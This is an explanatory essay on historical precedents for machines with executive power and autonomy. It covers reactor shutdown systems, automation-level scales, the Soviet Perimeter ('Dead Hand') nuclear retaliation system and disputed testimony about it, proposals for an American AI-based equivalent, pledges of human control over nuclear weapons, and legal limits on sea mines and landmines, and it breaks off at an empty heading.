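# Has Any Technology Ever Held Absolute Autonomy and Executive Power? The Historical Precedents

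## What would count as absolute autonomy and executive power

The FAA's *Automation* (2003), a chapter of design guidance from the US aviation regulator, defines automation roughly as having a device independently do a job that a human used to do. Most automation has low stakes, as with a dishwasher. In fewer cases, people have let machines do things that matter a great deal to others, such as firing weapons, overruling a pilot, selling shares, holding money or refusing a welfare claim. The history of those cases runs from sea mines and nuclear command systems to blockchain programs and, in the last few years, AI systems with the title of minister or director. It bears on a question that people now ask about AI in particular, which is whether anyone has ever given a machine authority to decide and act that no human could veto, stop or take back.

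The question can't be answered until "absolute autonomy" and "executive power" are defined. A loose definition would include even a mousetrap, which kills without anyone's approval. If the definition is strict enough to exclude any machine that someone could have destroyed, no technology has ever qualified. Neither definition is useful, because each settles the question before anyone examines a historical case.

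### What the two terms mean

Executive power is the power to put a decision into effect on people, property or weapons, and not merely to advise. In *Are There Decisions Computers Should Never Make?*, the philosopher James Moor (1979) separated the ability to make decisions from the power to make them. He pointed out that many people may be able to make a US president's decisions, but only one person at a time has the power to, and that power comes from an election under the Constitution. Another of his examples is the medical program MYCIN, which used more than 200 rules to work out which bacteria had infected a patient and which drugs to recommend, and could explain its reasoning. In a preliminary evaluation, experts found its recommendations acceptable in 75% of cases. MYCIN therefore had some ability to make decisions, but it had no executive power because a physician chose whether to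 follow its advice.

A machine has absolute autonomy when it acts without approval and no human can stop the act in time, withdraw the machine's power to act or limit what it can do. If a machine acts without approval but its owner can switch it off a week later, it has only the ordinary, common kind of autonomy.

Neither definition requires the machine to choose anything, and a tripwire makes no choices. Discretion is room to choose among outcomes that the rules do not settle in advance. Moor's example is a checkers program by the computer scientist A. L. Samuel. Samuel estimated that exploring every path through the game would involve perhaps 10^40 choices of move and take 10^21 centuries at three choices per billionth of a second. His program therefore looked a few moves ahead, scored the resulting positions with a weighted sum of board features, and adjusted the weights as it played,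 sometimes against itself. It played poorly at first but eventually beat a human champion.

The weighted sum is, in a sense, a fixed rule too, only a longer one. But an engineer can tell from the design papers what a safety switch will do at a given pressure, whereas Samuel could not have named his program's move in an unfamiliar position without running the program or doing its sums himself. On this view, discretion is a matter of degree, and machines had some of it decades before the historian Yuval Noah Harari claimed that AI is the first tool to make decisions. Moor distinguishes two senses of "decision". In the narrow sense, a decision is just the selection of a course of action, which a coin toss can provide. In the broad sense, it includes investigating and weighing the options, which the checkers program did.

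A machine can gain power through delegation or without it. Delegation is a grant of authority by a person or body that already holds it. A statute can delegate openly by providing that a computer's output counts as an agency's decision, which gives the machine legal power. If the law instead names a human official, and the official signs whatever the computer produces, the machine holds the power in practice but not in law. Other systems take power without any grant, as a computer worm does when it runs on machines whose owners never agreed to it. Because nobody granted the worm authority, it is a poor precedent for giving authority to a machine, although it may be very hard to stop.

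### Six questions, a thermostat and a reactor

Six questions make it possible to compare cases as unlike as a sea mine and a benefits computer:

1. How much discretion does the machine have?
2. Can it carry out its decision, or does a person have to do that?
3. Can a human stop or reverse a particular act in time? Doing so is an override.
4. Can anyone withdraw the authority itself? This is revocability, and it differs from override as sacking an official differs from countermanding one of his orders.
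5. How wide is its scope, meaning the range of matters, places and times over which it may act?
6. Who answers for the harm when it goes wrong?

A household thermostat is an easy case. It turns on the furnace when the room falls below a temperature that somebody chose, so it has no discretion, but it does act without anyone's approval. Anyone in the house can turn the dial, and the owner can take the thermostat off the wall. It controls only the heating of one building. If the pipes freeze, the owner bears the loss or disputes it with the installer.

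The automatic shutdown of a nuclear reactor is not much more sophisticated. The NRC (1999), the US nuclear regulator, cites an engineering standard under which the protective action happens "at values of the variables established in the design bases", which is a fixed rule by definition. The NRC's *Pressurized Water Reactor B&W Technology Crosstraining Course Manual* (2008), a training text, gives some of those values for one family of American reactors. Any of ten conditions automatically shuts down, or "trips", the reactor, including power above 105.5%, coolant leaving the reactor at more than 644°F, and coolant pressure above 2,370 pounds per square inch. Four independent channels of sensors and relays monitor these conditions. If only one channel registers a breach, the reactor keeps running. If a second channel does too, even for an unrelated reason, circuit breakers open and cut the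 current that holds up the control rods, which fall into the core. No one has to approve the shutdown, so the system has executive power over a power station.

Unlike the thermostat, the reactor's shutdown system is hard to override. The rods go fully in within a handful of seconds, according to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *Nuclear Energy Activist Toolkit #11*, which leaves operators no time to intervene. Each tripped channel also stays tripped until the condition has cleared and someone presses a reset switch. Cutting the power, the usual last resort against a machine, doesn't work either, because the relays need current to hold off a trip. A channel therefore trips if it loses its supply, or if a technician removes one of its protective modules. Operators have a button, but it can only start a shutdown. The NRC's predecessor, the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC, 1973), advised in *Manual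 Initiation of Protective Actions* that operators should be able to start any protective action by hand and that the action, once started, should run to completion.

Why would anyone build a machine like that? Moor gave the reason in the abstract. He took up the maxim that computers should never make decisions that humans cannot override, granted that it sounded the most reasonable of the maxims he considered, and rejected it. Suppose, he wrote, that computers drove cars with far fewer deaths than people do, and that accidents soared whenever people took back the wheel. There would then be a moral and prudential case for not letting them. Engineers have in effect accepted that case for reactors. The NRC manual cites a risk study of one plant that gave the shutdown system a "risk achievement factor" of 56,001, which is the multiple by which the estimated risk goes up on the assumption that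 the system has failed. The study's main worry about the system was that it might fail to act when it should. (Moor did keep one absolute prohibition. Computers should never decide what our basic goals and values are, and a pressure switch is in no danger of doing so.)

People can withdraw the shutdown system's authority, though the operator on shift can do so only in part. A key switch takes one channel out of service for testing. The wiring prevents anyone from doing this to a second channel at the same time, the control room shows a continuous warning, and any two of the remaining three channels can still trip the reactor. Operators can bypass four of the trip conditions to cool the plant down, but the same switch sets a new pressure limit of 1,820 pounds per square inch. Normal operating pressure is 2,195, so nobody can run the plant at full pressure with those protections off. Designers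 and regulators, who mostly work outside the control room, can make wider changes, but slowly. After the Three Mile Island accident, they added two trip conditions, one for loss of feedwater and one for a stopped turbine.

The system's scope is tiny, since it can shut down one reactor but cannot restart it or raise its power. Moor held that a computer can be causally responsible for a decision without being legally or morally responsible: "One cannot sue a computer." In the United States, one can sue the holder of the plant's licence, up to a limit. *From Technological Autonomy to Technological Bluff* (Hanks and Hanks, 2015) recounts how the Price-Anderson Act of 1957 capped that liability because the full cost of insuring against a major accident would have been prohibitive.

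The reactor trip therefore has executive power without absolute autonomy. No operator can stop it once it begins, which meets the condition that sounds hardest, but it fails the conditions on withdrawal and scope. Because it has no discretion, it seems more natural to say that the engineers made the decision years earlier and the relays carry it out.

### Where the human stands

Engineers often describe human control by a person's place in a loop. A person is in the loop if the machine needs their approval for each act, on the loop if they can watch the machine and stop it, and out of the loop if they can neither approve its acts nor stop them. Being on the loop depends heavily on having enough time to intervene. When a reactor shuts down automatically, the operator watches the panel but cannot intervene fast enough, so he is out of the loop for those few seconds.

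Supervision also has a problem that more time would not solve. Bainbridge (1983) noted the irony that designers of automatic plants may regard operators as unreliable and inefficient and want them out of the process, yet rely on them to take over when conditions turn abnormal, which is when the work is hardest.

Human approval can also be a formality. Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output even when other evidence contradicts it. Moor did not use the term, but he worried about something near it, users who accept a computer's output too uncritically. He also worried about deception, as when a company spokesman announces that a computer has decided on a 20% layoff, though the computer has only worked out which 20% of the staff have the least seniority. He thought such deception especially important because computers already made part of the decision about whether to launch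 missiles. His remedy was to ask, every time, what the machine is competent at and how anyone has shown it. Where people stop asking, the human in the loop does little more than sign off, and the machine has the power in practice. The override question therefore has to cover how people use their veto as well as whether they have one.

The best-known attempt to measure all this is a ten-level scale from Sheridan and Verplank (1978), in *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, a 188-page report on steering underwater vehicles and their mechanical arms from a distance. At the time people tended to speak of a system as either automated or not, and the scale was a reply to that habit, as *Modeling Human–System Interaction*, a later textbook, explains. The original table ran to three pages. In the short version that most later writers print, the human does everything at level 1,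 and at levels 2 to 4 the computer offers a full set of options, then a few, then a single suggestion. MYCIN would sit at level 4. Executive power begins above that:

| Level | What the computer does |
|---|---|
| 5 | Carries out its suggestion if the human approves |
| 6 | Gives the human a limited time to veto, then acts |
| 7 | Acts, then necessarily informs the human |
| 8 | Acts, and informs the human only if asked |
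| 9 | Acts, and informs the human only if it decides to |
| 10 | Decides everything and acts, ignoring the human |

At level 5 the machine acts only if a human approves (human in the loop), and at level 6 it acts unless a human stops it (human on the loop). From level 7 upwards, the human learns of the action afterwards, if at all. In 1978, level 10 was hypothetical for undersea work because engineers did not know how to build a fully autonomous robot.

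A thermostat lights the furnace without alerting anyone, but people can find out by looking at it, so it belongs at about level 8. A reactor trip turns on lights on a panel, which suggests level 7. The thermostat therefore ranks higher, even though it is easy to turn down and nobody in the control room can stop the reactor's rods.

The oddity arises because the levels describe how a person and a computer share a single task, and mostly what each tells the other. They don't account for whether the computer's control can be revoked, so a program that ignores its user today but that its owner can delete tomorrow gets the same 10 as a program that nobody will ever be able to delete. They also leave out scope, so full control of a greenhouse ranks above control of a missile force with a ten-second veto. This is hardly a fault in the original work. The textbook mentions critics who complained that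 the scale gave designers no guidance, and replies that it was never meant to. But a high level on the scale is weak evidence of absolute autonomy, which depends on revocability and scope.

### The other meaning of "autonomous technology"

An older school of thought uses nearly the same words for a different claim. The French sociologist Jacques Ellul argued in 1954 that *la technique*, the totality of rational and efficient methods in every field of life, had come to develop by its own rules and was no longer steered by politics or morals. Winner (1977) took up Ellul's idea in *Autonomous Technology* and used the title phrase for every view on which technology has somehow slipped out of human control. According to Son's encyclopedia article *Autonomous Technology*, Winner came to fault Ellul for leaving out human agency, and thought technology was only "semiautonomous" because people had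 let it drift by ignoring its politics. Son adds that the thesis concerns the technological system as a whole and explains little about any one device. Son therefore considers it irrelevant when critics cite the bicycle, whose shape owed more to what riders wanted than to any inner drive for efficiency.

The thesis is therefore about how societies develop, and a grant of authority to a particular machine neither proves nor refutes it. Ellul could be right even if every device had a working off switch, and a government's building one weapon that nobody could recall would not prove him right. Both subjects, however, involve whether a technology can be withdrawn. Hanks and Hanks compare technology to a ratchet because the more a society has built around a system, such as the car, the harder the system is to withdraw. Their example of a temporarily successful withdrawal is Japan, whose rulers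 suppressed firearms during the country's isolation and resumed arms production in the nineteenth century, when foreign powers looked like a threat. A legal right to take a machine's power away may be of little use if exercising it would do too much harm.

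## The Soviet Perimeter system for nuclear retaliation

By the mid-1980s the Soviet Union had Perimeter, often called Dead Hand, a system meant to fire its nuclear missiles after an attack had killed the leaders who could order a launch. It is a serious candidate for a machine with absolute autonomy because it covered most of a nuclear arsenal and was supposed to work when nobody was left to supervise it. But former Soviet officials disagree about whether a human still had to approve the launch.

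### The problem of a dead leadership

Nuclear deterrence depends on the attacker expecting retaliation. The Soviet Union allowed very few people to decide on a launch, which created a weakness, according to *The Structure and Operations of Strategic Nuclear Forces*, a chapter of a reference work on Russia's arsenal. If a first strike destroyed the central command post and killed the top leaders, the surviving missiles might have stayed in their silos because no one could send a valid order.

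General Andrian Danilevich, who served on the Soviet General Staff from 1964 to 1990, told the American interviewer John Hines that engineers first worked on preventing unauthorized launches and only later on guaranteeing a launch. The two aims conflict because a lock that stops a rogue officer from launching also stops a loyal officer whose superiors are dead.

Soviet leaders would also have had little time to respond to an attack. In an interview published in *Soviet Intentions 1965-1985* (Hines, Mishulovich and Shull, 1995), a study for the Pentagon, General Varfolomei Korobushin, a former deputy chief of staff of the Strategic Rocket Forces, said that satellites could detect an American launch about 30 minutes before impact. Commanders did not treat the attack as confirmed, however, until radar had tracked the missiles, about 14 minutes before the first one landed. He thought this was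 enough time, because the leaders could take more than ten minutes to decide and their order would reach every launch site in 13 seconds.

Those margins leave little room for a mistake or a slow telephone call, even if the leaders are alive and reachable. In *Inside the Apocalyptic Soviet Doomsday Machine*, the journalist Thompson (2009) connects Perimeter with Moscow's fear in the early Reagan years that the United States might strike first. In December 1983 the Americans began installing accurate Pershing II missiles in West Germany, and Soviet planners assumed they would have only 10 to 15 minutes between radar detection and impact. The Pershings may have made the system more urgent, but they can't have been the original reason for it. Bruce Blair, a former American missile launch officer who became a scholar of nuclear command, dates the scheme to the 1970s.

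### How Perimeter worked

The fullest public description comes from Thompson, who got most of it from Valery Yarynich, a retired colonel who had helped build the system and had spent 30 years in the Strategic Rocket Forces and the General Staff. The journalist David Hoffman also relied on Yarynich for his book *The Dead Hand* (2009).

Perimeter normally lay semi-dormant, and a high official had to switch it on during a crisis. *Russia's Doomsday Weapons* (Blair, 1993) describes this step as a "fail deadly" message from the General Staff to a special radio station. The message contained part of the codes that kept lower ranks from launching missiles on their own, so the station could act without Moscow from then on. The leaders were delegating their authority in advance, to be used only if they later stopped communicating.

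Once switched on, the system monitored a network of seismic, radiation and air-pressure sensors for signs that a nuclear weapon had exploded on Soviet soil. If it found them, it checked whether any communication links to the General Staff's war room still worked. If they did, and a certain time passed without further signs of attack, the system shut down, on the assumption that someone with authority was alive to order a counterattack. Thompson says this interval was likely between 15 minutes and an hour.

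If the links were dead, launch authority bypassed the usual chain of command and passed to whoever was on duty in a protected bunker. That person might have been a minister the leadership had sent there during the crisis, or a 25-year-old junior officer. According to Yarynich, that person then had to decide whether to launch.

A decision to launch would first have sent up command missiles, which would have flown over the nuclear missile fields, broadcasting launch orders and codes by radio. Korobushin said that the command missiles' silos could withstand pressures of 240 kilograms per square centimetre, against just over 100 for the silos of the ordinary missiles. According to *The Structure and Operations of Strategic Nuclear Forces*, the broadcasts would last between 20 and 50 minutes, and missiles in silos could launch on receiving them without any action by their crews. Submarines and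 bombers could probably pick up the signal too.

In the stages before the bunker, the machinery had no discretion. It tested a handful of conditions, as the reactor shutdown system did, though a wrong reading would have had very different consequences. Once the order left the bunker, the machinery had enormous executive power, because officers at the silos could not refuse an order that did not pass through them.

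### The test of November 1984

On 13 November 1984, American intelligence tracked two Soviet long-range missiles launched 40 minutes apart in what looked like an ordinary test. Nine years later, Blair explained in the *New York Times* that the launches had been an exercise of the whole retaliation system, and he traced the path of the order from start to finish.

The General Staff, working from a simulated war room in Leningrad, sent the "fail deadly" message to the radio station in the Moscow military district. The station passed a launch order to a command missile, a modified SS-20, at the Kapustin Yar test site. Once within radio range of missile fields in Kazakhstan, the SS-20 relayed the order from space. An SS-18, a heavy intercontinental missile, then left its silo and flew to a test area on the Kamchatka peninsula.

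Blair based this on interviews with Russians who had designed and operated the system, and he wrote that American officials corroborated key details. The test is good evidence that one message could set off a chain ending in the launch of an intercontinental missile. It is much weaker evidence about what would have started the chain in a war, because officers on the General Staff activated the system in the exercise, and Blair does not describe anyone being cut off or a sensor detecting an explosion.

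### Was there ever a fully automatic version?

Much of the confusion comes from using one name for both the basic system of command missiles and an automatic trigger that could launch them. Vitaly Katayev, who had advised the Communist Party's Central Committee on strategic weapons, distinguished the two when Hines interviewed him in 1993. Leaders could launch the missiles themselves if an attack was about to arrive and the normal procedure would take too long. The automatic trigger was the other way to launch them, and Katayev used the name "Dead Hand" only for this trigger.

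The command missiles certainly existed. The dispute is about the trigger, and five former insiders gave these accounts of it:

| Witness | Position | What he said about an automatic trigger |
|---|---|---|
| Danilevich, 1992 | General Staff officer | The idea existed, but it was too dangerous and the Soviets dropped it |
| Korobushin, 1992 | Rocket forces general | It was in place and nobody needed to press a button, but it was off except in a crisis |
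| Katayev, 1993 | Central Committee adviser | It worked by the early 1980s, once a leader had unblocked it |
| Viktor Surikov, 1993 | Missile engineer and institute deputy director | His team designed it and his superiors approved it, but the military rejected it |
| Yarynich, 2009 | Helped to build Perimeter | Engineers designed several automatic systems before 1985, and the high command rejected them all |

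Korobushin and Surikov contradict each other most sharply. Korobushin told the Americans that the trigger existed. But in Hines and colleagues' record of his interview, Surikov, who designed the trigger, says that Marshal Sergei Akhromeyev, the chief of the General Staff, rejected it on the advice of Korobushin, a general he trusted. Surikov is the only one of the five who tells this story, and the interviewer inferred that Akhromeyev made the decision some time after early September 1984. If that date is right, Katayev must be wrong that the trigger was working by the early 1980s.

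Katayev and Korobushin agree with each other, but they are not independent witnesses. Korobushin's interview took place in Katayev's office, and Katayev joined in. The interviewers had tried to see people separately to keep witnesses from influencing one another, but they admitted that this was not always possible. They wrote up both men's remarks on the trigger from notes, without a tape.

Danilevich was not entirely consistent either. He first described a missile that would launch after seismic readings showed a massive strike, and compared it to an American system. When Hines objected that someone had to push a button in the American system, Danilevich agreed. A little later he said that full automation could cause an accidental nuclear war and that the idea had gone no further.

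*The Structure and Operations of Strategic Nuclear Forces* gives a technical reason for the rejection. In the original plan, the supreme commander could activate Perimeter at the first warning of an attack. If its command post then received no order to stop within a set period, it would launch the command missiles by itself. This is level 6 on Sheridan and Verplank's scale. Such a time-limited veto depends on communications that a nuclear attack is likely to destroy. The planners considered that they might be unable to stop the countdown after a false alarm, and by all indications the Soviet Union never deployed this version.

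That conclusion would be stronger if it came from a new source. According to the chapter's notes, almost no information is available on Russian nuclear command, and Blair and Yarynich are among the few sources for the chapter's description of it. Both men had been writing about Perimeter since 1993, so several publications that seem to confirm one another may all rely on them.

Not everyone accepted the conclusion. *Previously Classified Interviews with Former Soviet Officials Reveal U.S. Strategic Intelligence Failure* (Burr and Savranskaya, 2009) introduces the interviews for the National Security Archive, an American research institute. It leaves open whether the trigger ever became fully operational, and cites a 2002 book by the military historian Steven Zaloga and a 2003 article by Blair for the view that it did.

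Blair's 1993 article was less definite. He called the apparatus "totally automated" apart from a small team that had to be present for "certain mechanical procedures". The Independent reported that other specialists at the time generally thought his theory unlikely but by no means impossible. The team he described may well be Yarynich's bunker crew. If so, the two men agreed on the equipment but disagreed on whether the crew were there to make a decision or to follow instructions.

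Yarynich stressed that the crew "can" launch, meaning that they did not have to. Thompson doubted that any officer would hold back while sitting underground with a checklist, surrounded by evidence that the enemy had just destroyed his country. Yarynich said he did not know whether he would press the button himself. The designers gave the officer a veto, but he has almost no way to check what the sensors report, and nobody knows how often people in his position would refuse to launch.

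It seems more likely than not that the Soviet high command considered a fully automatic trigger and rejected it. Danilevich, Surikov and Yarynich all describe a refusal, and two of them had worked on the hardware. Surikov also had no obvious reason to invent the failure of his own project. But this conclusion rests on the memories of a few men, several of whom were uneasy about talking to Americans.

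Even the most automatic version described by these witnesses would have been inactive until a leader turned it on, and a living leader could presumably have turned it off. It would have gained absolute autonomy only once everyone able to revoke its authority was dead or cut off. This would have been unusual, because most grants of power lapse when the person who gave them is gone.

### What is known about the system today

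The date Perimeter began operating is uncertain. Katayev said the early 1980s, Thompson gives 1985, and a radio interview with Thompson on KPBS (2009) gives 1984. Its later history is even harder to establish.

Yarynich told Thompson in 2009 that the Russians were continually upgrading Perimeter, and that he no longer knew whether the final control was a button, a key or some other switch. ABC News' *Russia's 'Doomsday Machine' Still Ready for Action?* (2009) quotes Thompson's view that the system was still in place but on lower alert. Pavel Podvig, a specialist on Russia's arsenal, described it to Thompson as just another cog in the machine. According to *The Structure and Operations of Strategic Nuclear Forces*, the earlier versions were replaced by one with command missiles based on the mobile SS-25, which people can launch from the central command post or a reserve one. On that description,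 Perimeter had become mainly a backup radio channel.

In December 2011 the commander of Russia's rocket forces, Sergei Karakayev, told the newspaper *Komsomolskaya Pravda* that Perimeter existed and was on duty. In July 2025 Dmitry Medvedev, the former Russian president, mentioned "Dead Hand" in a public threat to Donald Trump, which shows little more than that the name is still used in threats. Outsiders don't know under what conditions Russia would switch the system on, who would be in the bunker, or whether anyone has automated the steps that the crew used to perform. The public evidence therefore doesn't establish whether a Russian computer could start a nuclear war today.

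### Did it make war less likely?

Yarynich was proud of Perimeter and believed it had made the world safer. Alexander Zheleznyakov, a former official of the Soviet space programme, also told Thompson that the system's purpose was to restrain the country's own leaders.

When radar shows what might be incoming missiles or a flock of geese, a leader without Perimeter has only minutes to decide whether to launch. If he waits and the attack is real, he may lose the ability to respond, so he has a strong reason to launch on doubtful evidence. With Perimeter, he can switch the system on and wait, because it will retaliate even if an attack kills him and will stand down if no weapons explode. A nuclear explosion on Soviet territory is also much easier to confirm than a launch thousands of miles away. Yarynich said that the system existed "to avoid a tragic mistake".

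This is a good argument for building a machine that sounds insane, but it assumes that the leader trusts the machine to retaliate and has no better reason to launch early. Korobushin's testimony casts doubt on the second assumption. He told Hines that the main objective in designing the rocket forces' control systems had been the ability to launch as soon as they detected an attack. The Soviet Union kept that option alongside Perimeter, so a frightened leader could still have used it. The only evidence that Perimeter calmed anyone in an actual crisis is what two supporters of the system said about its purpose.

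Blair wrote that nobody could know the risk of an accidental launch, but that it clearly rose in a crisis, which is when leaders would activate Perimeter. Thompson asked Yarynich what would happen if an earthquake, a reactor meltdown, a power cut and a computer virus coincided and looked like war. Yarynich answered that the people in the bunker would still have to act. In that case, Perimeter's safety depends on the same officers whose behaviour he could not predict. *The Whole Point of the Doomsday Machine is Lost* (2009), a comment on Thompson's article from the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, granted that the real system had safeguards that the machine in the film *Dr. Strangelove* lacked, but argued that it could still turn a single accident into a nuclear holocaust.

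The idea of a doomsday machine is older than Perimeter. Thompson, following the writer P. D. Smith, traces it to a February 1950 radio broadcast in which the physicist Leo Szilard imagined hydrogen bombs that could cover the earth in radioactive dust and kill everyone. A country close to defeat could halt an invasion by threatening to set them off. The film *Dr. Strangelove* (1964) bears on the other main objection, which concerns secrecy. In the film, the Soviet Union has built such a device but has not yet announced it when a rogue American general attacks, so it deters nobody and destroys the world anyway.

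The Soviet Union kept Perimeter secret, which may have been a mistake. Thompson found no evidence that senior officials in the Reagan administration knew of the system. Neither George Shultz, secretary of state for most of Reagan's presidency, nor Yuli Kvitsinsky, the chief Soviet arms negotiator when it was built, had heard of it. If American planners believed that killing the Soviet leadership would prevent retaliation, a system they didn't know about would not have changed their minds.

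Thompson says the Soviets kept Perimeter secret partly because they feared the Americans would find a way to disable it. His main explanation is that Perimeter was meant to deter Soviet leaders from acting too soon, so only they had to know about it. The secrecy objection therefore defeats the claim that Perimeter deterred the United States, but not the claim that it restrained Soviet leaders. Moscow could have had both benefits by announcing that the system existed and keeping the technical details secret, and Yarynich himself wanted Russia to publicise it.

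### The American solution, and a proposal to copy the Soviet one

The United States had the same problem and some of the same equipment. Its counterpart to the Soviet command missiles was the Emergency Rocket Communications System, a radio transmitter on a Minuteman missile that could broadcast launch orders if other communications had failed. The Americans also built seismic and radiation sensors to detect nuclear explosions around the world. According to Thompson, they never connected the sensors to the rockets because they feared an accident.

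The United States relied on people to make the decision to launch. From 1961 to 1990, an aircraft known as Looking Glass was always in the air, with a crew that could order missile launches if the command centres on the ground were destroyed. The United States told the Soviet Union about it. Blair writes that American commanders also had standing authority to order nuclear retaliation if they lost contact with national leaders and saw signs of nuclear explosions on American soil. These arrangements existed from the 1950s until at least the mid-1980s, and in 1993 he presumed that they were still in force.

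Perimeter tested for nearly the same conditions. Blair called the American arrangement another version of the doomsday machine, "with less technical gadgetry but more distribution of launching authority". The arrangement avoids the danger of a faulty sensor starting a war, but more people could start one through misjudgement. Although it leaves the decision to people rather than machines, it takes that decision away from elected civilian leaders. Blair wanted the president to revoke the arrangement.

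In August 2019 two American specialists in nuclear deterrence, Adam Lowther and Curtis McGiffin, proposed going further towards automation. In their article for the website War on the Rocks, *America Needs a "Dead Hand"*, they argued that new Russian and Chinese weapons, such as hypersonic missiles and stealthy cruise missiles, could leave a president too little time to detect an attack, decide on a response and order it. They suggested that the United States might need an artificial intelligence system that could do all this fast enough, using responses that leaders had chosen in advance.

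Lieutenant General Jack Shanahan, who then ran the Pentagon's Joint Artificial Intelligence Center, opposed the idea the following month. He said he was as keen as anyone on using AI in the armed forces, with the one exception of nuclear command and control. Luke O'Brien, replying on the same website, argued that the United States should not pursue its own Dead Hand.

Despite the title, the proposal differs from Perimeter in its timing. Perimeter, as Yarynich described it, let leaders wait, because retaliation would come after nuclear weapons had exploded and contact had failed. Lowther and McGiffin wanted the United States to be able to respond before an attack disabled its command system. A machine that acted that early would have to rely on warning data, which geese and faulty radars can corrupt. The argument that Perimeter served as a restraint does not support such a machine and, if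 anything, counts against it.

Danilevich had already suggested an alternative when he spoke to Hines in 1992. He thought that a reserve of weapons an enemy could not destroy, such as mobile missiles and submarines, made automatic launch unnecessary if several command centres could reach them. Soviet planners thought that a tenth of the original arsenal would do unacceptable damage. The United States has long kept missile submarines at sea so that they would survive an attack. Submarines do not protect the president, however, so Lowther and McGiffin's worry about who would give the order remains. A succession of people with the authority to give it can address that worry. They would be slower than a computer, but weapons that survive the attack do not have to be launched immediately.

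### Promises to keep humans in control

Governments have since begun to say publicly that they will not hand this decision to machines. In a joint paper for the 2022 review conference of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, the United States, Britain and France declared that they would maintain human control and involvement in all actions critical to informing and carrying out decisions to use nuclear weapons. After Joe Biden and Xi Jinping met in Lima on 16 November 2024, the White House announced that both leaders had affirmed the need for human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. It was the first such joint statement by American and Chinese leaders.

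A US defence act of December 2024 put part of the principle into law. It states as policy that the use of AI should not compromise the requirement of positive human action in carrying out a president's decision to use nuclear weapons. The act matters because the two leaders' joint statement in Lima does not bind their successors, and Biden left office two months after the meeting.

As of October 2026, the international commitments are still political declarations without inspections or penalties, and Russia, which has Perimeter, was not a party to either. Inspection would also be difficult, because foreign inspectors can count missiles but can't easily tell whether a computer in a command bunker is advising an officer or replacing him.

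The declarations also leave "human control" undefined, and the Soviet case shows why the definition matters. Perimeter as Yarynich described it would probably satisfy the Lima statement, because an officer made the final decision. Katayev's version might too, because a leader had to unblock the trigger. But hours could pass between his decision and the launch, and he would expect to be dead by then. A stricter promise would require someone with authority to approve the launch after the attack had begun, and would specify what that person must be able to check first.

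## Landmines and sea mines

Mines are the oldest weapons in mass use that strike without a person choosing the moment or the victim. A soldier buries a landmine and leaves, and it explodes when someone steps on it, which may be the next morning or forty years later. By most accounts, Perimeter still needed an officer in a bunker to approve a launch.

Chatham House's *International Law Applicable to Naval Mines* (2014), a summary of a legal experts' workshop, traces the sea mine to a prototype that Ming China developed in the sixteenth century, mainly against pirates. Navies first used sea mines extensively in the Russo-Japanese War of 1904–05, when they laid thousands around Russia's eastern ports. Both fleets suffered heavily, and the mines continued to damage merchant ships after the war.

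### Contact and signature

The simplest mines react to contact. On land the trigger is usually pressure or a tripwire, and at sea it is usually a ship's hull striking a mine moored below the surface. A contact mine cannot distinguish a warship from a ferry. If a mine drifts, the navy that laid it typically cannot control where it goes and may lose its own ships to it.

A signature mine senses a passing vessel's magnetic field, sound or water pressure, and it fires only if the readings fit a pattern that its makers or users have set. The most elaborate kind that Chatham House describes is the rising mine, which navies can moor in water as deep as 2,000 metres and which releases a weapon when a vessel meets its targeting criteria. The American CAPTOR, short for "encapsulated torpedo", worked this way, with a homing torpedo inside a capsule anchored in deep water. Its electronics distinguished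 submarines from surface ships by their sound. When they detected a submarine, the capsule released the torpedo, which then searched for its target.

CAPTOR was therefore much less dangerous to merchant ships than a contact mine, and much more capable of attacking distant targets. But a sound profile describes a type of vessel, so a neutral country's submarine may also match it. The crew that laid the mine could not know which submarine would set it off, or when.

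Some advanced sea mines let their owners switch them off and on again with coded sound signals. This feature is separate from the sensors, so better sensors alone don't allow anyone to intervene. Navies could in principle fit it to any mine, according to Chatham House, but they rarely do so with the cheaper moored and drifting types, which are also the least discriminating.

### The one-hour rule of 1907

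After the Russo-Japanese War, the dominant naval powers wanted to ban mines, especially unanchored ones. Emerging naval powers objected because they wanted mines for blockades and for slowing pursuers. The two sides compromised on Hague Convention VIII of 1907, conceding in its preamble that a complete ban was impossible at the time.

Article I, as published by the U.S. State Department, forbids unanchored contact mines unless they become harmless within an hour after whoever laid them loses control of them. Anchored mines must become harmless as soon as they break loose. The one-hour limit suited both sides of the negotiation because a fleeing warship could drop mines behind it and get away, and a merchant ship that came later would be safe.

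The 1907 rule is an early and unusual legal limit on a weapon outside human control. It allows the people who laid a mine to lose control of it, but the mine must disarm itself within a limited time afterwards. It doesn't require anyone to approve the explosion or be able to prevent it. Under the rejected plan for Perimeter, by contrast, silence from the commander would have led to a launch.

The rest of the convention is weaker. States that lay anchored mines must "do their utmost" to make them harmless within a limited time, and must announce the danger zones as soon as military needs permit. They may not mine an enemy's coast with the "sole object" of intercepting commercial shipping, but a navy that claims another purpose as well may still do so. The convention also applies only if every country in the war has joined it, and no war since 1907 has strictly met that condition.

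Chatham House nonetheless considers the convention binding on all states because it has become customary law. Lawyers disagree about which mines it covers. According to the workshop's summary, it applies only to contact mines, and the general rules of war govern signature mines. A commentary on War on the Rocks holds that the 1907 rules would cover signature mines too. The first reading fits the wording better, since the articles refer throughout to "automatic contact mines".

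Chatham House adds that a mine able to discriminate between targets need not become inactive if it breaks loose, because its users should have programmed it to attack only legitimate targets. This seems too generous. A submarine sounds the same after a war ends, so the mine could still attack it when it is no longer a lawful target.

### From expiry dates to a ban

States took much longer to limit landmines. *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026), a position paper from the International Committee of the Red Cross, recounts the steps. A 1980 protocol restricted mines and booby traps, but states soon judged it inadequate. In 1996 they amended it to require fencing, monitoring and other protection for civilians, and to limit how long some mines could keep working.

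Those limits are a more exact version of the one-hour rule. They apply to anti-personnel mines that forces scatter from a distance or lay outside fenced and monitored ground. At least 90% of the mines must destroy themselves within 30 days. Each must also have a backup, such as a battery that runs down, so that no more than one in a thousand still works as a mine after 120 days.

A mine's built-in expiry date is useful because it works even if the army that laid it has retreated or lost its maps. But it doesn't protect a farmer who crosses the field before then. The ICRC holds that such a mechanism alone does not satisfy an attacker's duty to take all feasible precautions.

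Most states went further in 1997 and banned anti-personnel mines altogether. The Mine Ban Treaty forbids its members to use, stockpile, produce or transfer them, with no exception for mines that deactivate themselves. It defines an anti-personnel mine as one designed to explode through the presence, proximity or contact of a person, so it does not cover anti-vehicle mines or mines that a soldier sets off on command. The ban therefore depends on whether a person chooses to fire, even when the explosive and the injuries are the same. For example, a member's army may keep a charge that a soldier fires by wire while watching the target, but may not attach a tripwire to that charge.

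### Who sets them off

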